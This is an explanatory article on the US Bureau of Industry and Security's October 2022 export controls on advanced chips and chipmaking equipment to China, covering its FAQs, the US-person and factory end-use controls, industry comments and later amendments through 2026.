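# BIS FAQs on the October 2022 US Export Rule for Advanced Chips and Chipmaking

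## What did the October 2022 rule restrict, and what guidance did BIS publish on it?

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, released a rule that limits exports to China of advanced computer chips, the machines that make them, and related technical help. Over the next fifteen months BIS explained parts of the rule in a public briefing, a session with an advisory committee, and three sets of frequently asked questions (FAQs). It also changed the rule twice in that time, so earlier answers may be out of date.

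BIS regulates exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Goods in the United States, US-made goods abroad and some foreign-made goods are "subject to the EAR." Many of these items have an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code on the Commerce Control List that exporters use to find out why the government controls an item and which destinations require a license. Other controls, called "end-use controls," depend on how an item will be used. Under such a control, even an ordinary screw can require a license if the seller knows it is going to a factory the control covers.

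The October 2022 rule is an "interim final rule", which means that it took legal effect first and BIS collected public comments afterwards.

### The rule and its three starting dates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the restrictions in the text of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The restrictions took effect in three steps.

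| Effective date | What needed a license from then on |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Certain chipmaking machines (new ECCN 3B090); any item subject to the EAR bound for a factory in China that makes chips beyond set technical thresholds; items for building chipmaking equipment in China |
| 12 October 2022 | Support by "US persons" for such factories, even with goods that are not subject to the EAR |
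| 21 October 2022 | Advanced chips (new ECCN 3A090) and computers containing them (4A090); items for supercomputers in China; more foreign-made goods, including those going to 28 named Chinese organizations |

Companies can apply for a license to do what the rule restricts, but BIS announced that it would start from a presumption of denial in most cases. It promised case-by-case review for chipmaking items going to plants in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. BIS expected about 1,700 extra applications a year, about 1,600 of them for chips and computers. From 21 October 2022 to 7 April 2023, a temporary general license let some companies keep using Chinese plants for steps such as assembly and testing.

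The rule restricts what US persons do as well as goods. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control US persons' activities connected with nuclear explosives, missiles and a few other things. Earlier controls of this kind generally applied only when the person knew about the forbidden use. BIS reasoned that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry had made this difficult to know, so it required a license for work connected with advanced chip production even when the person cannot tell what the chips are for.

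"Foreign direct product" rules make some foreign-made goods subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A chip made in Taiwan, for example, can be covered if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. The rules also require "knowledge" of a particular destination or use, and the EAR counts having reason to know as knowledge. BIS wrote two new rules of this type, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers. It also widened an existing rule to cover 28 organizations already on its Entity List, a register of parties that need special permission to receive US-controlled goods. Seven of the 28 are national supercomputing centers.

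### The guidance, in order

BIS began receiving questions before the rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 13 October. That day Thea Kendler, the Assistant Secretary in charge of export administration at BIS, gave a public briefing. She answered some of the more than 100 questions received and promised FAQs "on a rolling basis". BIS posted her text, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022), on 28 October. Readers need the briefing for BIS's account of the chip performance threshold and the temporary general license, because the first two FAQ documents say little about the threshold and do not explain the license.

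The first of those documents, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), came out on the same day as the briefing text. These October 2022 FAQs answer ten questions under six headings: general questions, definitions, deemed exports and reexports (the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals), "U.S. person", licensing and license review policy, and encryption. That is few compared with the hundred or so original questions, though some of those surely overlapped.

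On 2 November, Kendler spoke to the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which advises BIS on its controls. Her second *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) took five further questions, mostly about end uses in China. She said the October FAQs covered the most common questions to date and that more would follow. She also paraphrased several FAQ answers and told the committee to check the posted wording for specifics.

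The next version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), is dated 25 January 2023. It updates the October text and has the same ten questions.

On 25 October 2023, BIS published two new interim final rules, one on chipmaking equipment and one on advanced computing (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), dated 29 December 2023, explains these amended rules in 29 numbered questions. Twelve concern License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing), a standing permission for certain chips, which did not exist when BIS wrote the earlier FAQs. Many of the December 2023 answers address provisions that are not in the October 2022 rule, so they do not simply replace the older ones.

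### What changed between October 2022 and January 2023

Very little changed. Set side by side, the October text and the January text differ in substance in two of their ten answers.

| Answer | Subject | Change in January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| I.A1 | Hong Kong and Macau | Macau goes from outside the rule to inside it |
| II.A1 | Meaning of "facility" | None |
| II.A2 | Several production lines or buildings on one site | None |
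| III.A1 | Release of technology to foreign nationals | None |
| IV.A1 | Who is a US person | None |
| IV.A2 | Which US-person activities need a license | "or Macau" appears in five new places |
| IV.A3 | How to file a US-person application | None |
| V.A1 | Licenses that predate the rule | None |
| V.A2 | Private authorizations for companies operating in China | None |
| VI.A1 | Chips and computers with encryption | None |

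In October BIS said that Hong Kong has the same license requirements as the rest of China, but that Macau is a separate destination to which China-specific requirements did not apply. Exporters should still watch for red flags when shipping to Macau, it added. BIS then extended the same controls to Macau in another interim final rule, published on 18 January 2023 and effective a day earlier. It reported this change in the January FAQs, adding that Macau otherwise keeps its separate status under the EAR. BIS attributed the change to its own review of the rule and to questions it had received since October. It also updated its answer on US persons, who now needed to ask about advanced factories in Macau as well as on the mainland.

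The updated introduction also gives a later deadline for public comments, 31 January 2023 instead of 12 December 2022. The new deadline was six days after the updated FAQs came out.

In both versions, BIS ends its guidance on US-person activities with the same sentence, saying that it is considering revisions to make the rule as clear as possible. Companies had been hoping for more guidance on this subject. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Issue More China Chip Controls FAQs 'as Soon as Possible'* reports that someone asked Kendler at an online conference in late January 2023 whether the coming FAQs would say more about US persons. She answered "absolutely", and said that further FAQs were in draft but had come out "a little bit more slowly than I originally had hoped". The 25 January document adds nothing on US persons except the references to Macau. The December 2023 FAQs include four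 answers on the US-person controls, but these deal with the controls as BIS rewrote them in October 2023.

### How much weight an FAQ carries

In the Macau episode, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the regulation first and the FAQ a week later, because an FAQ cannot create a license requirement. An FAQ is the agency's published interpretation of the regulation, and the regulation itself is what binds exporters. The current BIS index page, *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions*, states that its information creates no rights enforceable in an administrative, civil or criminal matter. A company in trouble could presumably still cite an FAQ to show that it had acted in good faith, but not as a legal entitlement.

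Officials' statements of purpose have the same limit. On 2 November, Kendler was asked whether one of the equipment controls was meant for foreign toolmakers in China or only for Chinese ones. She replied that the intent was to restrict the Chinese companies, but that the control as written applied to both.

In practice, companies still follow FAQs closely. *Navigating the New Export Maze* (Morgan Lewis, 2024) observes that BIS and other agencies have used them to set out regulatory and enforcement priorities. FAQs can also announce planned changes to a regulation. *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024) notes that the December 2023 set previewed at least one revision. The set's answer on ECCN 4A090.b, for example, addresses a paragraph that BIS had left blank even though License Exception NAC covered the computers that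 belonged in it. BIS told exporters to check those computers against the exception's requirements anyway and promised to fix the paragraph later.

For questions about a particular factory or transaction, the EAR offer a more formal route, the advisory opinion, in which BIS responds to the facts a company describes. The October 2022 and January 2023 FAQs both point US persons to this procedure when they are unsure about a specific plant. In December 2023, when asked whether a research line that makes only prototypes counts as a place of "production", BIS requested more details, for instance through an advisory opinion request, instead of answering. That is reasonable when the answer depends on the facts, but it gives no guidance to others with the same question.

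In comments dated 13 January 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), or SIA, whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, thanked BIS for the October FAQs. It singled out the statement that later steps such as assembly, testing and packaging fall outside the factory control. SIA asked BIS to put this and other FAQ statements into a final rule, and to explicitly exclude further back-end steps, including wafer testing. It argued that clear answers help companies comply and keep competition level. The request is stronger because BIS can amend an FAQ whenever it likes, and BIS said in the FAQ document that it would.

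BIS had also said a final rule would follow the comments, but the October 2023 rules that responded to them were again interim final rules.

### SIA's complaint about complexity and prior comment

SIA also objected to the rule's complexity, which helps explain why the FAQs mattered so much. It called the rule "among the most novel and complex EAR provisions ever published" and counted nine types of foreign direct product rule in force. It argued that only a small group of specialists could understand both these provisions and the supply chains they apply to. Some other companies, it said, would break the rule without knowing it. Others would refuse lawful sales or design US parts out of their products to be safe, which would hurt US suppliers without improving security.

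SIA had an obvious interest in this issue because China brought in 36% of US chip revenue in 2021, and it did not estimate the sales lost to excess caution. Still, companies could plausibly lose sales this way, and BIS's forecast of 1,700 extra applications does not measure that effect because it counts companies that conclude they need a license. SIA was concerned about the work of determining whether a license is needed, across what it said were tens of millions of affected items. In some cases, it expected that work to cost more than the profit on the sale.

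SIA also complained that nobody outside government had a proper chance to comment beforehand. BIS said in the rule that both the 2018 Act and the general exemption for military and foreign affairs exempt export rules from the usual duty to propose a rule and hear objections. The Act has a separate procedure for emerging and foundational technologies that includes a comment period, but BIS declined to use it for the chipmaking equipment, citing urgency. SIA answered that Congress had China-specific chip controls in mind when it created that procedure, and that BIS had named AI chips in 2018 and chipmaking equipment in 2020 as technologies it was studying under it. SIA acknowledged that BIS had probably consulted its advisory committees, but said the schedule was too compressed for this to be of much use.

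SIA wanted BIS to go back to publishing significant rules as proposals, and to delay their start so that companies could prepare. That would give buyers time to stock up before a rule took effect, but a round of comments before October 2022 would probably have caught some of the points that BIS then had to clarify in FAQs, such as what a "facility" is.

### FAQs since 2023, and what became of the old ones

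BIS has continued to amend these controls and explain them piecemeal. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), published on 16 January 2025, revised the chip provisions and corrected amendments from 2 December 2024. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance on a November 2023 license requirement for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It followed this with a one-question FAQ, in a version dated 17 June. *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) confirms that the guidance also covers products that contain the most tightly controlled chips but carry other ECCNs.

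The latest change is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule of 19 November 2026. It restricts exports to overseas data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies from the same group of countries. The Bureau's home page links to FAQs on the rule.

BIS's index of guidance has a single entry for advanced computing, dated 2026, and no separate entries for the 2022 and 2023 FAQs. Both FAQs are still on BIS's website, and neither the index nor the documents mark them as withdrawn. Someone who finds the October 2022 FAQs through a search engine will therefore read that the rule does not apply to Macau, with no warning on the page that this is out of date.

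## What may a US person do for an advanced chip factory in China?

Under the October 2022 rule, a US person needed a license to approve a shipment to an advanced chip factory in China, to deliver it, or to service equipment there, even if the goods were foreign-made and not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Office staff who only handled the paperwork generally did not need one. A year later BIS lifted the requirement for most individuals who work for American and allied companies, but kept it for American companies.

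A "US person" here is a US citizen, permanent resident or protected individual (such as a refugee); a company organized under US law, including its foreign branches; or anyone in the United States.

### Why the control covers people as well as goods

If a Japanese company builds an etching machine in Japan without the US content or technology that would make it subject to the EAR, BIS cannot require a license for the machine. But it can require an American engineer to get a license to repair it.

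Section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already prohibited US persons from giving unlicensed "support" to programs for weapons of mass destruction and to foreign military intelligence. Support includes shipping items that are not subject to the EAR, facilitating their shipment, and servicing them. The section also lets BIS inform US persons, individually or through a public notice, that an activity needs a license because it could involve such support. In the October 2022 rule, BIS gave that notice to all US persons by adding § 744.6(c)(2), which covers work connected with advanced chip production in China.

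BIS therefore did not have to show that any particular factory makes chips for weapons. It argued that faster chips can handle the data needed to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. That is true of advanced chips in general, but many of them go into ordinary commercial products, and repairing one machine in a chip factory is only remotely connected to building a warhead.

*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), BIS's October rule on chipmaking equipment, summarizes a comment that no US ally had told its citizens that helping advanced chip production in China could in itself support weapons of mass destruction. SIA cited provisions of Dutch and Japanese law that would allow those governments to do so, and warned that companies not subject to the US control would take over the work. If the allies would not join, SIA wanted BIS to license US persons' services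 for civilian uses wherever non-US providers offered an equivalent.

### What § 744.6(c)(2) covered in 2022

The paragraph had nine subparagraphs, which apply the same three activities (shipping, facilitating a shipment, and servicing) to three situations.

| Situation | Items covered | What the US person must know |
|---|---|---|
| A factory in China that makes chips beyond the thresholds | Any item | That the item will be used to develop or produce chips at such a factory |
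| A chip factory in China whose level is unknown | Items that match Commerce Control List entries for chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology | That the item will be used to develop or produce chips at a factory in China |
| Any user in China | Items that match ECCN 3B090, the 2022 entry for certain advanced chipmaking machines, and related software and technology | Nothing about the use or the user |

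All three rows concern items that are not subject to the EAR, since other provisions cover items that are. "Items" include software and technology, so the rows can cover emailing a production recipe as well as shipping a machine.

### Authorizing, delivering and servicing

In its October 2022 FAQs, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the control applies to people who authorize a shipment or transfer, carry out the delivery, or service items, which includes maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing them. This list is narrower than the vague word "facilitating," which a cautious company could have applied to almost any employee.

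BIS then named work that does not need a license:

- administrative or clerical tasks, such as arranging for shipment or preparing financial documents
- otherwise carrying out someone else's decision to approve a restricted shipment
- development or production work that is not directly related to providing or servicing specific items for advanced factories in China.

The exemption does not protect people when there is evidence that they knew of a violation. It also covers only the first two rows of the table above, because BIS tied it to the first six subparagraphs. A clerk who booked freight for a foreign machine matching 3B090 therefore had no explicit protection. This may have been an oversight, since Kendler did not mention any such restriction when she summarized the exemption on 2 November 2022.

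Before going ahead, US persons are supposed to find out what the factory makes. BIS listed things to check, such as public information, the item's capability, proprietary market data and the customer's end-use statements. SIA complained that companies had little guidance on how much assurance from a customer is enough, and that two exporters could reach different conclusions about the same factory. BIS later said of the parallel control on goods that getting a customer's statement is good practice but not conclusive. It added that deliberately avoiding the information is itself a violation.

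### Does a US person need a license without knowing what the factory makes?

In the October 2022 FAQs, BIS answered yes without qualification, and Kendler repeated this to the advisory committee. But when the factory's level is unknown, the regulation requires a license only for items that match the listed entries, as the second row of the table shows. BIS's introduction to the rule also limits the unknown-factory case to items that "meet specific technical parameters".

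The difference between the FAQ's wording and the regulation's matters for suppliers of ordinary goods. Suppose a US sales manager properly checks a Chinese chip factory, cannot tell whether it makes advanced chips, and approves a shipment of foreign-made light bulbs to it. Light bulbs match none of the listed entries, so the manager would need a license under the FAQ's wording but not under the regulation's, which prevails. However, a manager who ignored obvious signs would have "reason to know", which the EAR treat as knowledge.

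The difference is much smaller for toolmakers because the listed entries include low-level ones. For example, ECCN 3B991 covers general equipment for making electronic parts, along with components specially designed for that equipment.

In response to a question, BIS confirmed in October 2023 that the control depends on knowledge, and rewrote the opening of the paragraph to make this clearer. For listed items, the control still applies to a toolmaker who is unsure about a factory but knows that the items will be used to make chips in China.

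### An example: three Americans at a Japanese toolmaker

A toolmaker based in Japan sells a machine to a Chinese factory that it knows makes advanced chips. The machine is not subject to the EAR and does not match 3B090. Three of the employees involved are US citizens. The October 2022 rule and FAQs applied to them as follows.

The sales director who approves the shipment needs a license, because approving it is authorizing it.

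The colleague who books the freight does not need a license, because BIS lists arranging for shipment as an example of clerical work. She loses this protection if she knows that the director needed a license and did not have one.

An engineer who repairs a machine at the factory needs a license even if he is following his manager's instructions. The exemption for carrying out a decision covers decisions to approve shipments, not repairs.

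If a Japanese colleague approves the sale instead, no US person has authorized it. The American can presumably still book the freight, because there is no violation for her to know about. The company would also have to send a non-American engineer. A business with enough non-American staff could therefore comply by reassigning work and still supply the machine to the factory.

Unlike the person who books the shipment, a US freight carrier would need a license to deliver the machine, because delivery is one of the three restricted activities. BIS confirmed in 2023 that, for logistics companies, the prohibited acts are making the delivery and authorizing it.

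### Applying for a license

US persons apply for a license through SNAP-R, the online filing system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The form has no category for services, so BIS told applicants to mark the application as a reexport, cite § 744.6 under "Additional Information", and enter "U.S. person activity" in the special purpose field.

In 2022 these license applications were unlikely to succeed, because the rule's presumption of denial applied to them too. BIS expected only five extra applications a year for shipments to factories known to be advanced. That figure is a poor measure of how many people the control affected, because many companies would not bother to apply when denial was almost certain, as SIA pointed out about the rule in general. In October 2023 BIS added a presumption of approval for cases in which a foreign-made item outside the EAR performs the same function,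 which partly met SIA's request.

### What SIA still wanted to know

In January 2023, after reading the FAQs, SIA still asked whether nine kinds of work counted as "facilitation" or "support". It asked separately about expediting, or pressing a supplier to send a part sooner, when the part is bound for a restricted factory. In October 2023 BIS answered an almost identical list from an unnamed commenter.

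| Activity that SIA asked about | Reply from BIS in October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Back-office services such as IT, finance and human resources | Not facilitation, if administrative or clerical staff are only carrying out a decision |
| Order intake and processing | Same |
| Invoicing and collecting payment | Same |
| Legal advice on the EAR | Same |
| Referring business to non-US persons | Same |
| Compliance clearance of licensed shipments | Facilitation, but already authorized |
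| Administrative and limited servicing support for licensed shipments to Entity List companies | Facilitation, but already authorized |
| Management oversight | Needs a license if it involves decisions on shipments that require one |
| Tax-related work | No reply |
| Expediting a part | No reply |

The condition about clerical staff is a poor fit for some of these activities, such as legal advice, because lawyers are not clerical staff and their advice does not carry out a shipping decision. Elsewhere in the same document, BIS excluded legal and regulatory advice from facilitation without that condition, so lawyers may probably give it.

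It is less clear whether a US person may refer a Chinese customer to a non-American colleague. The person making the referral is likely to be a salesperson or a manager, whom the answer, read literally, does not cover. BIS did say that US persons at multinational companies can comply by "simply excluding themselves" from restricted activities, but it did not explain how much they may do to make sure that someone else takes over.

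Expediting is uncertain for a similar reason. BIS defined facilitating as making a shipment easier "by helping to bring about" the shipment, including through any activity directly responsible for it. Pressing a supplier to deliver a part might be only clerical work, but it could count as facilitating if it is the reason the part arrives.

Another commenter asked whether BIS would presume that senior executives had facilitated a sale they knew nothing about. BIS replied that this depends on the facts of the case, including what the executive should have known. Cutting off information that would normally reach a company's American executives, to keep them from knowing about such sales, may itself be a violation.

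SIA also noted that the control on goods covered items for building chipmaking equipment in China, but § 744.6(c)(2) had no matching provision for US persons who ship foreign goods for that purpose. It asked BIS to confirm that these US persons did not need a license. BIS instead replied that the revised § 744.6 might require one, depending on the item and its use. It also warned that foreign persons who do such work, or who direct US persons to do it, could be added to the Entity List.

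### The exclusions that BIS added in October 2023

The October 2023 rule condensed the nine subparagraphs into three, one for each row of the first table, and extended them from China and Macau to all countries under a US arms embargo. It also clarified that servicing includes installation. The new exclusions matter more than these changes for most US employees.

The broadest exclusion, § 744.6(d)(4), exempts individuals from the license requirement if their employer is based in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 or A:6, which are lists of allies and partners, and has no majority owner based in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS explained that allied governments "maintain or may establish" suitable controls. Japan is in group A:5, so all three Americans in the example could now do their jobs without a license. The exclusion does not cover an American engineer employed by a Chinese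 chipmaker.

In one passage of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described this exclusion as one for companies, so people asked whether companies were covered. BIS answered in its December 2023 FAQs that the exclusion covers only natural persons. The questioner then asked how a company could act other than through its employees. BIS replied that the exclusion was meant to end discrimination against Americans who work for non-US companies in allied countries.

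This makes sense for the Japanese toolmaker, which is not a US person and so does not need a license of its own. It helps an American toolmaker much less, because although the engineer is no longer personally at risk, the company still needs a license to send her to repair a foreign-made machine at an advanced factory.

The exclusion in § 744.6(d)(5) is also available to companies but is much narrower. It concerns the most tightly controlled chipmaking machines, which BIS had moved from 3B090 to other entries. US persons may install and service foreign-made versions of these machines without a license under that part of the control, unless the work is at a factory that makes advanced chips.

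The exclusion covers only servicing the machines, not shipping them or approving their shipment. The December 2023 FAQs are confusing on this point. Asked whether shipping and approving shipments were also restricted only at advanced factories, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began its answer with "Yes", but then said that this part of the control applies to all three activities and that the exclusion covers only servicing. In its next answer, about factories whose level is unknown, BIS stated more clearly that this part of the control applies "regardless of end use or end user". An American company may therefore repair such a machine at a Chinese factory that makes only older chips, but it needs a license to deliver one there.

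That answer works for shipments but leaves unclear whether the exclusion covers repairs at a factory whose level is unknown. The separate provision on unknown factories would probably require a license for those repairs anyway.

### Effects on US staff

BIS wrote that the (d)(4) exclusion would reduce a "disincentive to employ U.S. persons", which suggests that the original control had discouraged companies from employing them. BIS later mentioned discrimination, which implies that some companies had treated American employees differently, but it did not say how many people this affected.

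BIS said it regretted that companies may have paused or ended activities that the October 2022 rule did not restrict. One company reported that its engineers had been advised to stop all operations, though it attributed this to the control on goods for making chipmaking equipment, not to the control on US persons.

The most recent chip rule, from November 2026, does not appear to change what US persons may do. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the main changes, and none concerns the control on US persons. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security did amend the part of the EAR that contains § 744.6, and it had already revised the chip provisions several times since 2023. Anyone planning to rely on the exclusions should check the current regulation rather than the December 2023 FAQs.

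## Which factories and end uses in China are covered?

The October 2022 rule covers individual buildings in China, not whole companies. If an exporter knows that any production line in a building makes chips beyond the thresholds below, it needs a license to send anything subject to the EAR for making chips there, even simple ones. Separate provisions apply when the exporter does not know how advanced a factory's chips are, and when items will be used to make chipmaking tools. BIS redrafted all of these provisions in October 2023 and extended them to the same countries as the US-person control.

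### The production thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security set a threshold for each of three kinds of chip.

| Kind of chip | Main use | Threshold in the October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Processing | Non-planar transistors, or a production node of 16/14 nanometers or less |
| DRAM | Working memory | A production node of 18 nanometers half-pitch or less |
| NAND | Storage | 128 layers or more |

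A "node" is a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means a more advanced node. Non-planar transistors rise above the chip's surface instead of lying flat on it. "Half-pitch" is half the distance between repeating features.

A logic chip meets the threshold if it is either non-planar or made at 16 or 14 nanometers or below. In the October 2022 briefing, Kendler described the threshold as non-planar chips "of" 16 or 14 nanometers or below, which sounds as if a chip must meet both conditions. The regulation would also cover a factory making non-planar chips at 22 nanometers, which her description leaves out.

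The numerical thresholds are also hard to apply. One commenter told BIS that "technology node" has no consistent technical meaning, and that manufacturers can make small features with equipment intended for larger ones. Another asked how to calculate the half-pitch. BIS agreed with both in October 2023. It moved the thresholds into a new definition of "advanced-node integrated circuits", which takes its logic nodes from a 2016 industry roadmap and explains how to calculate the half-pitch for DRAM. In December 2024, BIS replaced the half-pitch test with measures of DRAM cell area and density.

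A third commenter saw no security reason to restrict sales to NAND factories, since NAND is widely available. BIS replied that it had chosen the 128-layer threshold to separate memory that anyone can buy from memory that raises security concerns, but it gave no market figures.

### How § 744.23 works

Section 744.23 of the EAR, an end-use control, requires a license when an exporter has "knowledge" that an item is destined for a listed use. The section covers supercomputers and three uses connected with chipmaking.

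| Use in China | Items covered in October 2022 | Change in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or producing chips at a factory that makes chips beyond the thresholds | Anything subject to the EAR | Later steps such as packaging excluded |
| Developing or producing chips at a factory whose level the exporter does not know | Chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the Commerce Control List | Later steps such as packaging excluded |
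| Developing or producing chipmaking equipment and parts | Anything subject to the EAR | Only items on the Commerce Control List, and only for certain equipment |

Exporters cannot rely here on license exceptions, which are standing permissions that normally cover things such as replacement parts. BIS can notify a company that a particular shipment needs a license, but companies must comply even without a notice.

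The Bureau of Industry and Security expected these three provisions to produce only 25 extra license applications a year. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that thousands of foreign suppliers of common components could face licensing obligations.

### One building at a time

In its October 2022 FAQs, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that a chip fabrication "facility" is a building where production at the restricted level takes place. The October 2022 rule did not define a chip factory, so BIS relied on an existing definition in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under which a facility is a building or outdoor area used for a particular purpose.

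One questioner described a company campus with 14 nm work in one building and 28 nm work in another. BIS answered that each building is a separate facility, so the control covers only the 14 nm building. If a restricted and an unrestricted line share a building, the control covers the whole building. US-made air filters for a 28 nm line would therefore need a license if a 14 nm line is in the same building, but not if it is in a separate one.

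This rule can be hard to follow when buildings on a campus share an address and an owner. BIS told exporters to use "sufficient due diligence" to ensure that their goods are only for unrestricted production, but did not say what would be sufficient. Because a shared address doesn't identify the building, a supplier presumably has to ask the customer which building the goods are for and whether they will stay there.

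After a factory forms the circuits on a silicon wafer, the chips still have to be assembled, packaged and tested, often at another plant. BIS excluded these later steps as long as they do not change the chips' technology level, but its answer was about separate assembly and test plants. A maker of test equipment pointed out that its machines still needed a license if the customer used them inside a covered factory, even though they do not affect how advanced the chips are.

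BIS agreed, and in October 2023 it amended the regulation to add an exclusion based on the production step instead of the building. The exclusion can cover equipment that only screens finished chips, but not equipment that monitors the manufacturing process. It does not name the wafer testing that SIA wanted excluded, but that testing probably qualifies as well.

### Research and engineering sites

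In October 2023 BIS also removed the words "semiconductor fabrication" before "facility", because some companies had read them as covering only the clean room or production floor. A facility is still a building, but the test is now whether "production" of advanced chips occurs there. BIS wanted to include places that do late-stage product engineering or early manufacturing steps, and research factories that may not manufacture in volume. It left out buildings where only "development" takes place, to avoid covering offices that design consumer chips.

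It is still unclear how the control applies to research factories. The EAR define development as everything before serial production, including prototypes and pilot production, so a line that makes only prototypes would seem to be a development site and outside the control. In its December 2023 FAQs, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that "facility" includes development and engineering work at research factories that may not make chips in volume. But BIS declined to say there whether a prototype-only site counts, even if it is incapable of serial production.

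The two answers are compatible if the rule covers a research factory only when it makes at least some chips beyond the prototype stage. The factory's development work would then be covered too, because the control applies to development in any building where advanced production occurs. This is probably the best reading of the rule, but BIS had the chance to confirm it and did not. A supplier that ships to a prototype line without a license or an advisory opinion is therefore taking a risk.

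### Factories whose level is unknown

As with the control on US persons, an exporter who does not know a factory's level of production needs a license only for listed items, and BIS has again been careless about this limit in its guidance. In the October 2022 briefing, Kendler said the control also applies "if you do not know the level of production", without mentioning the limit. The December 2023 FAQs wrongly describe the factory controls, including the one on factories whose level is unknown, as covering all items subject to the EAR.

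Distributors may not know who will buy their stock. In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested that an exporter selling to a distributor with no customer yet could ask for a written promise that the distributor will either report the end user later or apply for any license itself.

A year later, BIS considered a distributor that knows some of its listed products go to chipmakers in China but cannot trace all of them. BIS said the distributor needs a license for every item except those it can tell will not be used to make chips in China. Taken literally, this requires a license even for items the distributor knows are going to factories that make only older chips. Elsewhere in the same document, though, BIS said the factory control does not apply when the exporter knows that a factory makes only older chips.

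The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) asked BIS to publish a list of covered factories. It argued that most suppliers of ordinary commercial goods cannot easily find out what a factory makes, particularly when several layers of buyers separate them from it. BIS had already published a partial list of military customers to help exporters comply with a similar control. SIA wanted the new list to be complete, if possible, and wanted BIS to update it as factories began or ended advanced production.

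Someone had made a similar request on 2 November 2022. Kendler replied that companies should check their own customers and that BIS would probably add more organizations to the Entity List. She noted that the control applies to every factory beyond the thresholds, whether or not it is listed.

In October 2023, BIS said it generally shared the industry's preference for naming companies on the Entity List. But the list would not be complete, so exporters would still have to investigate customers that were not on it. BIS mentioned 13 additions that month, but it had listed them for developing large AI models and AI chips, so they do little to help a supplier identify an advanced factory.

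The drawback of a complete list is that a factory could upgrade its production before BIS updated the list. A partial list would avoid this problem and still save each supplier from having to investigate the best-known factories.

BIS acknowledged that companies might abandon lawful sales or apply for licenses they did not need. It expected this problem to shrink, as a similar one had under the military control after BIS published FAQs and other outreach material. The comparison is not very reassuring, because exporters also had a list under the military control. BIS added that Chinese companies that are open about what they make would be less affected.

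### Designers, mask shops and distant suppliers

The control on advanced factories concerns making chips "at" a facility in China, but many suppliers never send anything directly to one.

Some chip companies only design chips and pay a factory to make them. On 2 November 2022, someone asked about a designer that planned to have a chip below 14 nm made at a restricted factory in China. Kendler answered that an exporter needs a license to supply the designer if the exporter knows the items are ultimately destined for a restricted use. She based this on the phrase "located in or destined to the PRC". In the published regulation, that phrase appears in the paragraphs on supercomputers, while the paragraph on advanced chip factories has only "located in the PRC".

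In January 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association again asked how a US export is for use "at" a factory if a design company uses it to create something that only later goes to the factory.

A better argument for BIS than the one Kendler gave is that § 744.23 applies to any item "destined for" a listed use. This works well for a component that ends up in the factory but is less convincing for design software that never leaves the designer's office.

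SIA also asked about photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern a machine projects onto a wafer. It asked whether a mask shop in a separate building is a chip factory, and whether making masks counts as making chipmaking equipment. BIS considers masks "equipment", but in October 2023 it removed them from the toolmaking control because masks aren't used to make tools. Exporters must still check whether a mask, or an item for making one, is destined for advanced chip production. BIS did not say directly whether a separate mask shop is a "facility", but that now matters less than where the masks go.

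SIA asked how far up the supply chain the license requirement reaches. Suppose a US company exports a part, a foreign manufacturer builds it into a module, another puts the module into a machine, and the machine goes to an advanced factory in China. BIS answered that the original exporter needs a license if it knows at the time of export that the part is ultimately destined for the factory. If it ships the part without that license, later companies cannot rely on the "de minimis" rule, which normally exempts foreign products with little US content.

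A supplier that does not know where its parts end up therefore does not need a license under this part of the control. But SIA feared that a single customer could change this for every supplier above it in the chain by certifying that some percentage of its products go to a covered factory. It asked whether all sales to such a customer would need a license, even if the percentage was small and unknown. BIS did not discuss percentages in its reply on supply chains, but its answer about distributors suggests that it would be strict.

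### Toolmakers in China

Asked in November 2022 about foreign toolmakers that build equipment in China for older chip factories, Kendler acknowledged that the toolmaking control covered foreign companies there, although BIS was aiming at Chinese ones. Kendler said license reviews would determine which exports to approve. However, the rule set a presumption of denial for toolmaking, even by US and allied companies, whose advanced chip factories received case-by-case review. BIS extended case-by-case review to these companies' toolmaking in October 2023.

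BIS also narrowed the control to items on the Commerce Control List, so ordinary screws and tubing are no longer covered. The control applies only when the items are for "front-end" equipment, which forms the circuits on the wafer, or for parts of that equipment. Commenters also wanted BIS to exempt tools for older chips. BIS refused because some tools can make both older and advanced chips, and because it wanted to slow the growth of a Chinese toolmaking industry that could undermine its other controls.

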